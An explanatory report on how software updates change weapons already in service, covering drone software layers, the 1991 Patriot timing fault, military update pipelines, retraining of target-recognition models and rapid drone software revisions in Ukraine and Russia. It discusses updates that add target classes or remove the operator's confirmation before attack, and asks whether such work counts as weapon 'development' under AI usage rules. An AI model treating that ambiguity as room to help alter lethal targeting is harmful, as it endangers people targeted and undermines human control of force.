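# Continuous software updates to weapons in service, and AI restrictions written for separate lifecycle stages

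## What does it mean to update a weapon that is already in service?

A weapon in service, or fielded weapon, is one that a military has issued to its forces for operational use. Most complex weapons now contain computers, and an update is any change to the programs, settings, data files or trained models on those computers. A trained model is software that gets its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions. Engineers can use updates to alter how a weapon behaves. Some updates only close a security hole, while others change which objects the weapon treats as targets or whether a person has to approve an attack. The weapon looks the same from the outside after either kind of update.

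Armed forces have updated weapons in this way for decades. The practice has become a problem for AI governance because AI models can now write much of the new code. Many of the rules that might apply, including AI companies' usage policies, treat designing, testing, deploying and maintaining a weapon as separate activities.

### The software in one drone

A small attack drone might have four rotors, a camera, a radio, an explosive charge and an onboard computer that can pick out vehicles in the video. Its software comes in layers, and engineers can change each layer without altering the airframe, camera or charge.

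Firmware is the lowest layer of software, the code on the chips inside individual parts such as the motor controllers, camera and radio. It starts each part up and turns commands into electrical signals. New firmware can fix a security flaw or correct a sensor that stamps the wrong time on its readings.

Flight-control software runs above the firmware. Many times a second, it reads the motion sensors and satellite receiver, estimates the drone's position and tilt, and sets the speed of each motor. Engineers sometimes rewrite this program, such as to let the drone navigate by camera where jamming blocks satellite signals. Often they only change numbers in it, such as the top speed or the steepest permitted dive. Radio settings are also mostly numbers. They include the frequencies, the pattern in which the link hops between them, the transmitting power, and what the drone does when the link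 drops. Switching to frequencies that the enemy is not jamming can be quick if the radio chip and antenna support them.

The recognition model is a neural network that takes in a video frame and puts boxes around objects, each with a label and a score. Its behaviour depends on a large file of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model's labels match those that people gave to example pictures. To make the drone detect tanks under camouflage netting, engineers collect pictures of such tanks, train the model further on them (retraining) and load the new weights. The rest of the drone's code can stay the same. The model may run on the drone itself (at the edge) or on servers in a data centre (in the cloud).

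Two more layers are outside the aircraft. The operator's software shows the video and sends commands. The step in which the operator confirms an attack may be only a button in this software and a matching check on the aircraft. The command network passes maps, target locations and orders between units. If engineers change how that network assigns targets, the drone flies to different places even though nobody has changed the drone itself.

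A software update can't give a daylight camera heat vision or enlarge a weapon's explosive charge, but the range of possible changes is wide and has grown. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, sorted military software by type in the Department of Defense's *Chapter 1. Who Cares*, part of a 2019 study. The board put off-the-shelf commercial programs at one end and wanted the military to use them unmodified in nearly all cases. Next came commercial programs that the military tailors, for instance through configuration files and parameter values. The board put software tightly coupled to custom hardware, such as target tracking in a ship's radar, at the far end and thought this software needed extensive testing in simulators and on ground rigs before release. The board also observed that weapon software was becoming less dependent on particular hardware.

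A layer's name doesn't reliably indicate how an update will affect the use of force, because a single layer can contain both weapon functions and supporting functions. Weapon functions find, select, aim at or attack a target, while supporting functions include logging and battery management. Six possible updates to the drone show how much the effects vary.

| Update | Where the change goes | What differs afterwards |
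|---|---|---|
| A. Security patch | Firmware or operator's software | Intruders can no longer use a known flaw |
| B. New radio settings against jamming | Radio settings | The link holds in places where jamming used to cut it |
| C. Fix for a timing fault that causes misses | Firmware or flight control | The drone hits targets that it used to miss |
| D. Retraining to recognise disguised tanks | Recognition model | The drone detects more examples of a target it could already attack |
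| E. Adding a new class of target | Recognition model and operator's software | The drone can pick out a kind of object that it used to ignore |
| F. Removing the operator's confirmation before attack | Operator's software and onboard checks | The drone attacks without a person approving the strike |

The table's order does not reflect how much work each update takes. Removing the confirmation step might mean deleting a few lines of code, while a security patch can change thousands.

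### Lifecycle stages and the reasons for them

Defence ministries traditionally divide a weapon's life into stages: research, development, testing, production, fielding, operation, maintenance and disposal. Defense Acquisition University, the Pentagon's school for procurement staff, describes five phases for large American programmes in *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. Officials analyse possible solutions, mature the technology with prototypes, engineer and test the system, produce and deploy it, and operate and support it. Three reviews, Milestones A, B and C, separate the first four phases. At each review, a senior official judges whether the programme is ready for the next phase and commits the money for it.

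The law requires some of these gates. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, a limited first run, until it has completed initial operational testing.

The arrangement suits hardware. *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), which contains the board's chapter, traces the American process to the Cold War, when the major powers were building expensive, long-lived aircraft carriers, submarines and fighter jets. Altering a hull or a missile body after production means new tooling and a recall of every unit already built. It made sense to concentrate scrutiny before production, when changes were still cheap, and approval at that stage settled most questions for every unit. The approved version became the baseline against which engineers compared later changes.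 Lawyers checking whether a state could lawfully use a new weapon could rely on the same logic because, as the barristers at Pump Court Chambers put it, "the thing you reviewed was the thing that went to war".

Legislators did foresee upgrades, and a similar American rule on survivability and lethality testing, in the text published on govinfo, also covers "product improvement" of existing systems and munitions. Testing must again come before production rises above the low initial rate. That timing works for an improved warhead, which a factory makes in batches. Software has no comparable production run, because a programme office with one finished copy can install it on every compatible weapon it owns.

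McQuade and colleagues found that most of the Pentagon managed software as if it were hardware. Officials fixed a specification, bought the product once it complied, and "maintained" it through block upgrades, which were large bundles of changes that each went through the whole procurement process again. They argued that because software is never "done", a process built around a finishing point keeps delivering programs that no longer fit the need.

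American budgets also follow the stages, though less neatly. The research and development codes in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) start at 6.1, basic research, and reach system development and demonstration at 6.5. The title of code 6.7, "Operational Systems Development", combines operation and development, which a strict sequence of stages would separate. The Pentagon added code 6.8, for software pilot programmes, in its budget request for 2021.

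### Two meanings of "deployment"

In weapons procurement, deployment means sending a weapon to the forces that will use it. MITRE's *Production and Deployment (P&D)*, a guide from a non-profit that advises the US government, describes the phase in which a programme produces the product and fields it to operational units. In software engineering, deployment means putting a release into the production environment, the live system that people are using. The Department of Defense's *DoD Enterprise DevSecOps Reference Design*, a guide to building military software in a continuous cycle, uses "deployment frequency" to mean how often a new release can go into that environment. The word "production" also differs between the two fields, since in manufacturing it means making units.

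An army might issue a drone in March and send it forty software releases by December. A rule that requires a check "before deployment" could then require one check or forty, depending on whether its drafters used "deployment" as the military does, for issuing the drone, or as software engineers do, for each release.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

In the best-documented early case of a wartime update, the update came too late. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The standard account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) by Congress's auditor, GAO, then called the General Accounting Office.

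The Army had acquired the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and expected crews to run it for only a few hours in one place. Against Scuds, crews left it on for days, and its arithmetic could not cope. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal. The computer's registers held 24 bits, so the program cut the number short. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* puts the shortfall at about 0.000000095, which means that each tick of the clock lost that fraction of a second. The Dhahran battery had been running for about 100 hours:

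100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

This agrees with the 0.3433 seconds that GAO reported. (GAO also printed the computer's own reading at 100 hours, 359,999.6667 seconds, which would imply an error of 0.3333. That looks like a misprint, because the other rows of its table fit the arithmetic.)

A third of a second mattered because the Patriot discarded radar returns from outside the range gate, the area of sky where it expected to find the missile next. As the clock error grew, the gate shifted away from the target, by 7 metres after one hour, 55 after eight, 137 after twenty and 687 after a hundred. Project officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours. The figure of 687 metres assumes a Scud moving at roughly 2,000 metres per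 second. Elsewhere GAO gave the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which makes the shift about 575 metres, still far from the missile.

Rounding alone does not explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times carry the same proportional error, the difference between them is wrong by only about one part in a million. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, traced the rest to an earlier update. When the Patriot went to the Gulf, programmers modified its twenty-year-old code to handle fast ballistic missiles and added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the rounding errors, which had been harmless, no longer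 cancelled and became dangerous.

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their batteries for fear that the devices would shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, and showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching a battery off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because arranging air and ground transport in wartime had taken that long. Without it the battery never engaged, though the software might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel also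 noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### What has changed since 1991

During the Gulf conflict the Patriot Project Office modified the system's software six times, and crews had to shut a Patriot down for at least one to two hours to install each version. The timing fix took the office five days to produce and another ten to reach Dhahran. Sending updates remotely can remove most of the delivery time. Developments Today reports that the Ukrainian company DevDroid now updates its combat ground robots this way. Updates have also become more frequent. McQuade and colleagues wanted military software improved every three months, and some drone makers in Ukraine work much faster than that.

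Trained models differ even more from the Patriot's software. Skeel could explain the Dhahran fault by identifying places in the program where a routine was missing. Retraining a recognition model produces a new set of weights with no comparable list of places to check, so engineers learn what has changed mainly by testing the model on pictures. The Defense Innovation Board similarly wrote that training differs from programming and that data becomes more important than code.

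Different people also make the changes now. In 1991 a central office wrote the software and crews installed it. Today a drone unit with a laptop can load its own firmware or change its drones' settings, and the manufacturer may never find out.

Suppose the Huntsville programmers could have asked an AI model to find every place where the timing routine was missing. GAO described the officials it interviewed there as responsible for "maintaining" the Patriot's software, and the weapon had been in service for years. Yet the correction changed where the weapon searched for its target, and so whether it could fire at all. A ban on helping to "develop" weapons would cover that request if the word refers to any work that changes what a weapon can do, but not if it refers only to the period before the weapon enters service.

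## How do armed forces deliver new software to weapons in service?

In 1991 the Army needed 15 days to write the Patriot's timing fix and get it to Dhahran. Armed forces now try to shorten both steps with a pipeline, a chain of mostly automated tools that builds, tests and packages each code change. The pipeline is part of DevSecOps, a way of working in which development, security checks and operation form one repeating cycle. The Defense Innovation Board's *Ten Commandments of Software* (2019) makes the military case for it, arguing that the Pentagon must be able to develop and deploy software at least as fast as its adversaries change tactics.

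*Software Engineering for Continuous Delivery of Warfighting Capability* (2025), a guide from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, describes in detail how to deliver new software to weapons in service. It is written for programme offices, engineers and testers. Its advice is optional, and many programmes fall short of it.

### One code change, from complaint to release

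Suppose crews report that the small attack drone keeps striking the ground just behind moving trucks. Recorded flight data show that the camera timestamps each video frame a tenth of a second too late, so the guidance software treats each frame as more recent than it is. A truck moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time, so the drone aims 1.5 metres behind it. Update C fixes this timing fault.

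The team adds the fault to its backlog, a ranked list of work that also includes requests for new features. It works in sprints, usually of one or two weeks. The programmer who picks up the timing fault writes a test before changing the code. The test might play recorded video of a truck moving at a known speed and require the aim point to fall within half a metre of the truck. The old code fails this test, and the programmer then writes just enough new code to pass it.

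A colleague reviews the change, and the programmer merges it into the main copy of the code, which is kept in a repository the government controls. The merge starts the pipeline. Build tools turn the source code into a program the drone can run. Analysis tools look for common programming errors, and security scanners compare the software's outside components with lists of known flaws. Automated tests check each part alone and then together.

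The pipeline also reruns the older tests that the team has kept, to check that the change hasn't broken something that used to work. This is called regression testing. The timing fix could easily cause such a failure. If engineers had tuned the drone's camera navigation while the timestamps were late, correct timestamps might make the drone drift when jamming blocks satellite signals. A regression test of flight under jamming would reveal the drift before any crew encountered it.

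Such tests find only faults somebody thought to look for. Running the Patriot's tracking program with its clock set to 100 hours would have exposed the shifting range gate, but programmers who expected short runs had little reason to write that test.

Simulated attacks are cheap, and engineers can run many at once on cloud servers. But they are less realistic than tests on the real camera and processor, which are less realistic than test flights. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering advises programmes to use a range of these methods. People will still want test flights of the new version if the drone carries explosives.

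People then review the automated results, along with those of any manual tests and security checks, and decide whether to release the software. The release team signs the approved file with a secret cryptographic key. The drone holds the corresponding public key and rejects any file whose signature doesn't match, which stops an enemy from loading altered software through the update channel.

The guide divides the steps after approval into delivery and deployment. Delivery places the release in a store from which units can fetch it, and deployment installs it in the operational environment. Most units near the front need automatic delivery but not automatic deployment, because a crew has to choose a safe moment to install the release so that a drone, for example, doesn't restart during a mission.

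A few units get the new version first, which engineers call a canary release. If their drones hit moving trucks and still fly properly under jamming, the other units get the update. If something goes wrong, the crews roll back to the previous version. Monitoring continues after the full release, and the findings go into the backlog for later updates.

Engineers can also install a function without turning it on. A feature toggle is a switch in the code that selects the old or the new behaviour, and a "dark launch" puts new code on live machines but hides it from users. A drone could therefore carry the code for a new class of target (update E) for weeks before anyone activates it. This makes a rule that requires a check "before deployment" ambiguous in another way, because "deployment" could mean installation or activation.

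### Continuous authorisation

Before a military computer system goes into use, an official has to accept its cybersecurity risk and grant an authorisation to operate. Traditionally, assessors examine the finished system first, and a large enough change can require another assessment. This is workable for a programme that releases software every two years, but not for one that releases it every two weeks.

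Under continuous authorisation, the official approves the organisation and its process instead of each release. The organisation must show that it constantly monitors its systems, actively defends them against intruders and controls where its software components come from. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering says that traditional risk assessments and authorisations then "become redundant". New versions that pass through the approved pipeline can be released without separate security authorisations.

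The approval covers only cybersecurity. A security patch (update A) and the removal of the operator's confirmation (update F) could pass the same scans, because the scans check code for flaws and cannot assess whether a person should approve an attack. Someone has to raise that question in the programme's requirements, its safety checks or a legal review of the weapon.

Continuous authorisation also depends on more security discipline than many weapon programmes have. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that only four of 19 rapid-prototyping and similar programmes had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to another procurement route. It also found that fewer major programmes than in the previous year had completed their assessments before key events.

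### Retrained models in the pipeline

Update D, which retrains the drone's recognition model to detect disguised tanks, fits this process less well because engineers can't correct one routine and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering warns in its chapter on machine learning that retraining to reduce one kind of error will typically increase other kinds.

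After the drone's model has been retrained to detect tanks under netting, it might also mistake hay bales under tarpaulin for tanks. Regression testing therefore matters more after retraining, and it is harder to do. Engineers compare the old and new versions on a set of labelled pictures that neither was trained on. The results are usually mixed. The new model may find 15 more tanks in a thousand pictures but raise four more false alarms, and someone has to decide whether that is an improvement, based on what other objects the drone is likely to encounter.

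One safeguard in the guide is run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor checks the model's inputs or outputs while the machine is working and switches to a simpler fallback when they look unreliable. The monitor has to be fast, and it has to recognise the model's mistakes, which is itself difficult. The fallback must also be good enough to use safely. On a drone, the fallback might be to hand the choice of target back to the operator, which works only while the radio link holds.

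Models also need updates when nobody has asked for a new capability. O'Hearn and Smith (2026) explain in *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* that a model's behaviour drifts as the data it receives in use diverge from the data it was trained on. Snow, new camouflage or a move to a different front could all cause this in the drone's model. Someone then has to notice the decline, collect new pictures and retrain the model, often with classified data and few people cleared to handle them. Without retraining, a weapon can end up performing worse than it did in testing, even though nobody has changed its software.

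American procurement rules give programme offices little help with updating AI models. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) worked through the planning documents required by the Pentagon's software procurement route for two invented programmes, one with AI and one with conventional software. The rules supported modular work and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no direction on governing training data, tracing model versions, deciding what should trigger retraining, and managing drift. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but programme offices had to find and interpret these for themselves. Because the programmes were invented, the test shows what the rules contain but not how real programmes cope.

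### The Software Acquisition Pathway

The Pentagon introduced a procurement route called the Software Acquisition Pathway in 2020. It grew out of the 2019 study *Software Is Never Done*. According to O'Hearn and Smith of the Software Engineering Institute, the institute and the Pentagon tested the new rules in pilot programmes before adopting them.

The pathway has two phases, planning and execution, whereas the older route for major weapons has five. During planning, the military users describe what they lack in a short statement of needs, agree how they will take part, and leave most details open. The programme office prepares strategies for buying, testing and securing the software. During execution, the team first builds a "minimum viable product", an early version for users to try and criticise. It then produces a "minimum viable capability release", the first version fit for operational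 use, and keeps adding to it.

The programme must demonstrate software that works for operational use within one year of first committing money to it. After that, it must deliver new capabilities at least once a year, and Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* encourages more frequent deliveries where practical.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) used models based on past military projects to estimate how much software a weapon's first release can contain. It found that a release finished in under a year is unlikely to exceed about 28,000 "equivalent" lines of code, a measure that gives less weight to reused code. With reuse, that could be at most 250,000 physical lines. This limit implies that programmers will write most of a large weapon's new software after the first usable version exists, though the limit may rise as AI models write more of the code.

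For software embedded in a weapon, the pathway's requirement to deliver new capabilities every year applies only after the military has accepted the host system for operational use. In the traditional sequence of stages, that is roughly where development ends and operation begins.

Few large programmes chose the pathway at first. On 6 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum, *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality*, which made it the preferred route for "all software development components of business and weapon system programs". According to the official answers to questions about the memorandum, published by Defense Acquisition University, programmes still in planning should adopt the pathway or combine it with another route. Those already under way can carry on and switch at the next logical point, and officials should ask any that stay out for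 a justification.

For a major weapon, the listed switching points include full-rate production and sustainment, the Pentagon's term for supporting a weapon in service. The Pentagon thus expects "software development components" in programmes already in sustainment. A drone built from off-the-shelf parts can go through the pathway whole, but a fighter with custom hardware has to be split, with the software on the pathway and the airframe and final integration on one of the slower routes.

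An office can formally adopt the pathway without changing how it works. O'Hearn and Smith found that some offices copied their old requirements documents into the new template for the statement of needs, which brought back the detail that the template was meant to remove. Other offices signed user agreements with people too far from the daily work to give useful feedback.

### Does development ever end?

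The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering largely drops the distinction between development and sustainment. It advises programmes to plan to keep at least one development team as the product team, and to "eliminate the shift to operations and maintenance". Hettema and Alexander, in *Leveraging Modern Systems Engineering Principles to Enhance the Department of War Software*, reproduce a diagram of the pathway that shows the execution phase as a loop labelled "Software is never done".

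The guide still groups its advice under stages such as requirements, design, coding, testing and operations, but these are now steps in the life of a single software change. It notes that different pieces of software can be in different stages at the same time. For the same drone, the timing fix might be in testing, the new target class in design and last month's radio settings in operation. The stages therefore no longer indicate how old the weapon is or whether it has entered service.

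Development still has endpoints, so "development never ends" is not literally true. Teams agree in advance on a "definition of done" for each change, and they give every release a version and a date. At least once a year, the military sponsor and the users must judge whether the software has been worth its cost, and the sponsor can end the programme by ceasing to pay for it. Hardware also limits development, since a drone's processor may be too small to run next year's AI model. But there is no longer a scheduled date after which everyone can treat the design as settled and any later work as upkeep.

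Some weapons don't follow this pattern. The US Air Force is fitting new engines to its B-52 bombers, a 1950s design that it expects to fly into the 2050s. Programme officials told GAO that they were not using an iterative strategy because every flight-critical system has to work fully from the start. Crews and mechanics still comment on the new software every few months, and the developers work their comments into its design.

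### How fast large programmes move

Most of the evidence on speed comes from GAO, which reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes every year. In July 2026 it reported that major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. That figure is based mostly on planned dates for a first usable capability, so it doesn't measure the time between updates to a weapon in service. The average for a similar group of programmes in 2019 was 10 years. GAO expects the average to keep rising because several programmes have postponed earlier milestones without moving their delivery dates.

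GAO found that 51 programmes reported using a modern software approach such as DevSecOps, down from 55 a year earlier. A larger share of them now collected feedback from users and took other recommended steps, but fewer than half used a software factory, the shared set of tools on which a pipeline runs. A programme office that reports using DevSecOps may therefore still lack much of the tooling for it.

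Only three of the 51 were on the Software Acquisition Pathway, up from none the year before: the Army's XM30 combat vehicle, a military satellite-navigation receiver, and FORGE, a ground system for missile-warning satellites. This is not a count of every programme on the pathway, because GAO's review concentrates on major programmes, and a programme on the pathway isn't legally a major one, however much it costs. It does indicate that, a year after the memorandum, the software of most of the largest weapons was still going through routes designed around hardware. GAO has found that the requirements rules on those routes generally leave out the principles of iterative development.

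Testing rules also differ by purchasing route. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital replicas of the product and keep asking users for their views. The policies for software programmes and urgent purchases included some of these practices. The policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not, and GAO found no sign of the practices in the planning documents of eight programmes it examined. Air Force test officials said engineers lost time they could have spent fixing faults because testers historically did not usually share their findings with a programme until the final report was signed.

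The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. It has also been reducing outside scrutiny. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to drop any work the law doesn't require and to cut civilian staff, and a memorandum in November called for less test oversight and simpler requirements. GAO had finished its draft before the November memorandum and did not assess it. Some of the lost oversight may have been duplication, but independent testers are the most likely to try what developers left out of their regression suites.

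The F-35 fighter programme planned frequent software updates but delivered them slowly. Air forces have flown the jet in combat since 2018. A large upgrade called Block 4 is meant to add weapons, sensors and electronic-warfare functions, and the programme office at first planned to release its software every six months. Much of Block 4 needs new onboard computers, known as Technology Refresh 3, but their software was not ready when Lockheed Martin began building jets with them. The Pentagon stopped accepting these jets in July 2023 and resumed a year later with an interim version of the software that was good enough for training but not for combat.

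In September 2025 GAO reported that Lockheed Martin had delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days. Unfinished software was only one of the causes. GAO also found that the Block 4 upgrade would be complete in 2031 at the earliest, at least five years later than first planned and with fewer capabilities. Throughout the delay, pilots kept flying the older jets while engineers continued developing software for an aircraft that had been in service for years.

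## How quickly has drone software changed in the war in Ukraine?

Drone makers in Ukraine and volunteer programmers in Russia have revised some of their software every two to four weeks. New functions have taken longer. One Ukrainian company began mass-producing drones with its guidance module, which steers a drone through the last part of its flight, nearly two years after the company was founded. Most of the figures on speed come from the software's developers, but two outside observers who followed Russian releases found a similar pace.

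### Jamming, disguise and the next version

The most common attack drones at the front are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. Most of them depend on a radio link, which jammers disrupt with radio noise. Suppose a unit starts losing drones near one village. The crews report where the link dropped and which software version each drone carried. Engineers study the flight records, work out what the jammer is doing, and change the radio settings (update B) or the underlying program. One crew tries the new version, other units install it, and fewer drones crash. The enemy's jamming crews then notice that drones are getting through and adjust their equipment, so the engineers have to start again.

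In *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) call electronic warfare in Ukraine a "continuous, software-driven contest". Electronic warfare covers jamming and spoofing (feeding a drone false signals).

Disguising vehicles starts a similar but slower cycle, because engineers need labelled pictures of the disguised vehicles before they can retrain the recognition model (update D).

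Manufacturers, engineers at the front and volunteers all change the software. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a former software engineer in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade who wrote custom software for his unit's ground robots, and reports that engineers in workshops along the front do similar work. Volunteer groups also write a lot of it, which they can do because most drones on both sides run open-source programs that anyone may alter. Manufacturers can send updates over a network or load them at the factory, workshop engineers can install them from a laptop, and volunteers share theirs through messaging apps or service centres.

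### Russian volunteers and their version numbers

The longest run of version numbers comes from Russian Hackers for the Front, a volunteer group described in Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*. The group opened a Telegram channel in July 2023 and a few weeks later released altered firmware for the DJI Mavic 3, a Chinese commercial quadcopter that both armies use. The firmware removed limits that the manufacturer had built in for civilian flying. By July 2025 the group had reached version 53, or about one version every two weeks if it skipped no numbers.

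Soldiers could not download this firmware and had to get each drone to a service centre, where staff installed it from a laptop the group supplied. The laptops apparently fetched new versions from the group's servers. The group seems to have wanted to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians. By August 2024 it had more than 400 centres, and by the end of May 2025 the network claimed to have modified 250,000 drones. The analyst Sam Bendett and others doubted the group's totals and said that nobody could verify them. Shakirov found them believable because they average one or two drones per centre per day.

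Central distribution also gave attackers a single target. In 2025 someone broke into the servers, put a false message on the laptops and switched the servers off. The group found no changes in the firmware installed during the week before the attack, but still told every centre to stop using the laptops until further notice.

In the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, a master sergeant in the Swedish armed forces traced the software of a second Russian group. The group's radio-link program was at version 5.2 in August 2024 and reached its tenth version almost a year later. Its flight-control program reached version 7.7 on 16 December 2025. The sergeant saw updates every month or even every two weeks, and noted that the programmers knew which version still worked best in which area. The frequent updates and the programmers' knowledge of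 each area suggest that crews were constantly reporting back.

Several versions were therefore in service at once, and the newest was not always the best for a given stretch of front, so the next change had no obvious baseline. The sergeant also counted at least 25 different builds from Russian developers, of which only about four received regular updates during 2025, so most were not updated as quickly as the war's reputation suggests.

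Working this fast has caused accidents. One software change, made to counter a Ukrainian method of crashing drones, also stopped the drones' own pilots from switching off the motors. Regression testing might have caught this side effect, which injured some people.

The Russian state has built on volunteer work instead of replacing it. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how engineers and volunteers try out ideas in "garage" projects and the state then pays to mass-produce whatever works in combat. Private drone schools speed this up because pilots test new equipment there during training and tell the engineers what is wrong with it.

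CSIS also judged that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. The absence of those parts is good evidence that nobody approves the V2U's attacks in flight, but it doesn't show how well the drone can distinguish a truck from a bus. According to CSIS, Russia has kept revising how it uses the V2U despite civilian casualties.

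*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, August 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had recovered unencrypted recognition software from a drone's wreckage and could read it. A side that can read such code may learn what the drone looks for and disguise its vehicles accordingly, which would force the other side to retrain the model.

### Remote updates to DevDroid's ground robots

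The Ukrainian company DevDroid equips tracked and wheeled robots for combat and supply work. In October 2025, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian company develops universal operating system for ground drones* listed four types of robot that ran DevDroid's shared operating system. Some carry ammunition and evacuate the wounded, and at least one also goes on combat missions, so a single software release can reach both cargo carriers and weapons.

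DevDroid said that by April 2026 it was updating its software every few weeks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *NATO impressed by Ukrainian combat robots, praise their key battlefield edge*, which relayed an account in Business Insider. The company also said that it could send some fixes within minutes, and that it could try out a new feature with one unit and have it on every robot within a week. Charter 97's *Ukrainian Combat Robots Got A Unique Chip That Amazed NATO* (2026) reported that DevDroid keeps a chat open with each unit day and night, so a crew can describe a fault as soon as it happens.

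DevDroid has since added AI-assisted detection to help operators find enemy soldiers at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. The system uses several cameras, including thermal ones.

Many robots may not last long enough to receive an update. On active parts of the front they usually survive only three or four missions, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026). New software would then reach the front mainly in replacement machines. Losses vary widely, though. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, and robots that last that long could go through many software versions. An attack drone that explodes on its first flight can only be updated before then, in a factory or a unit's store.

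### Guidance modules from The Fourth Law and NORDA Dynamics

Terminal guidance is another way to counter jamming. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects the target on the screen, and an onboard computer steers the rest of the way. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the attack continues.

The entrepreneur Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded The Fourth Law in 2023 to build such modules. A Ukrainian brigade commander quoted by the technology site dev.ua said his pilots had used the first one, TFL-1, since March 2025. The company announced it that July. In September it began mass production with the drone maker Vyriy, Hubina (2025) reported in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*. In July 2026, a drone with TFL-1 from another large manufacturer, TAF Industries, completed Ukraine's official registration, according to Channel 24's *Український FPV-дрон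 з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку*.

These are production dates and reveal little about the software. According to *The Fourth Law* by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Azhnyuk said in 2024 that the company was continuously refining its guidance, yet the product has been called TFL-1 throughout. A rule that identified the weapon by its product name would treat all of those revisions as the same weapon.

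Azhnyuk also predicted in September 2025 that most frontline drones would have similar guidance within six to nine months. In October 2026, after that period had ended, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using the company's autonomous drone. Use by dozens of units doesn't show that most frontline drones have such guidance. At a test flight NPR attended, the pilot chose a car and the drone flew itself to it. The head of the test team said that the neural network recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects, and that a human always selects the target.

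NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian-Estonian company, makes a rival module called Underdog, and its plans would shift more of the work from the pilot to the software. *Ukraine’s Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, published by Ukraine's Arms Monitor in 2025, described a module that took over once an operator had designated a target. By August 2026 the company had issued terminal-guidance update 0.8 and said that more than 200 Ukrainian units used its technology, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Palladyne AI and NORDA Dynamics plan integration of swarm and terminal-guidance autonomy*.

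In November 2026 NORDA was finishing an AI version. InternetUA's *Українська NORDA Dynamics показала систему оптичної навігації для БПЛА* reports that with the basic module the operator searches the video for a target and marks it by hand, whereas the AI version uses a neural network to search for nine classes of target and highlight what it finds. The operator then picks one and approves the attack. The company was also preparing version 9 of its guidance software for fixed-wing drones. That number may belong to a different series from 0.8, so we can't use the two to work out how often NORDA issues releases.

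NORDA's chief executive, Nazar Bihun, said the company plans to combine recognition, guidance and satellite-free navigation, and to reach fully autonomous strike missions in early 2027. If it does, software will have taken over the search for targets, and then the rest of the mission, within about two years of the 2025 description. The AI version resembles update E, and a mission without an operator would match update F. The company could sell all of these versions under the name Underdog.

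The variety of drones slows this work. Ukrainian forces used about 400 types in May 2025 alone, and a module meant to fit most of them has to work with many different airframes and flight controllers.

### The Delta command system

Delta is one of several Ukrainian programs that collect reports and images from many sources and share them between units. Kostiuk and colleagues trace how these programs grew from volunteer projects into a loose network linking sensors, weapons and commanders. At first, the programs showed where everybody was. Now they also sort and rank information so that commanders can decide faster. Kostiuk and colleagues credit the programs with shortening the time between spotting a target and firing at it, but give no figure.

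More automation may follow. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported in 2025 that more than 250 service members were using Clarity, a program that scans drone images and flags possible targets, and that it might be connected to Delta. Clarity reportedly cuts image processing time by up to 90 percent. If the two systems were connected, drone crews could receive more targets per hour while flying the same aircraft.

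### How combat footage becomes training data

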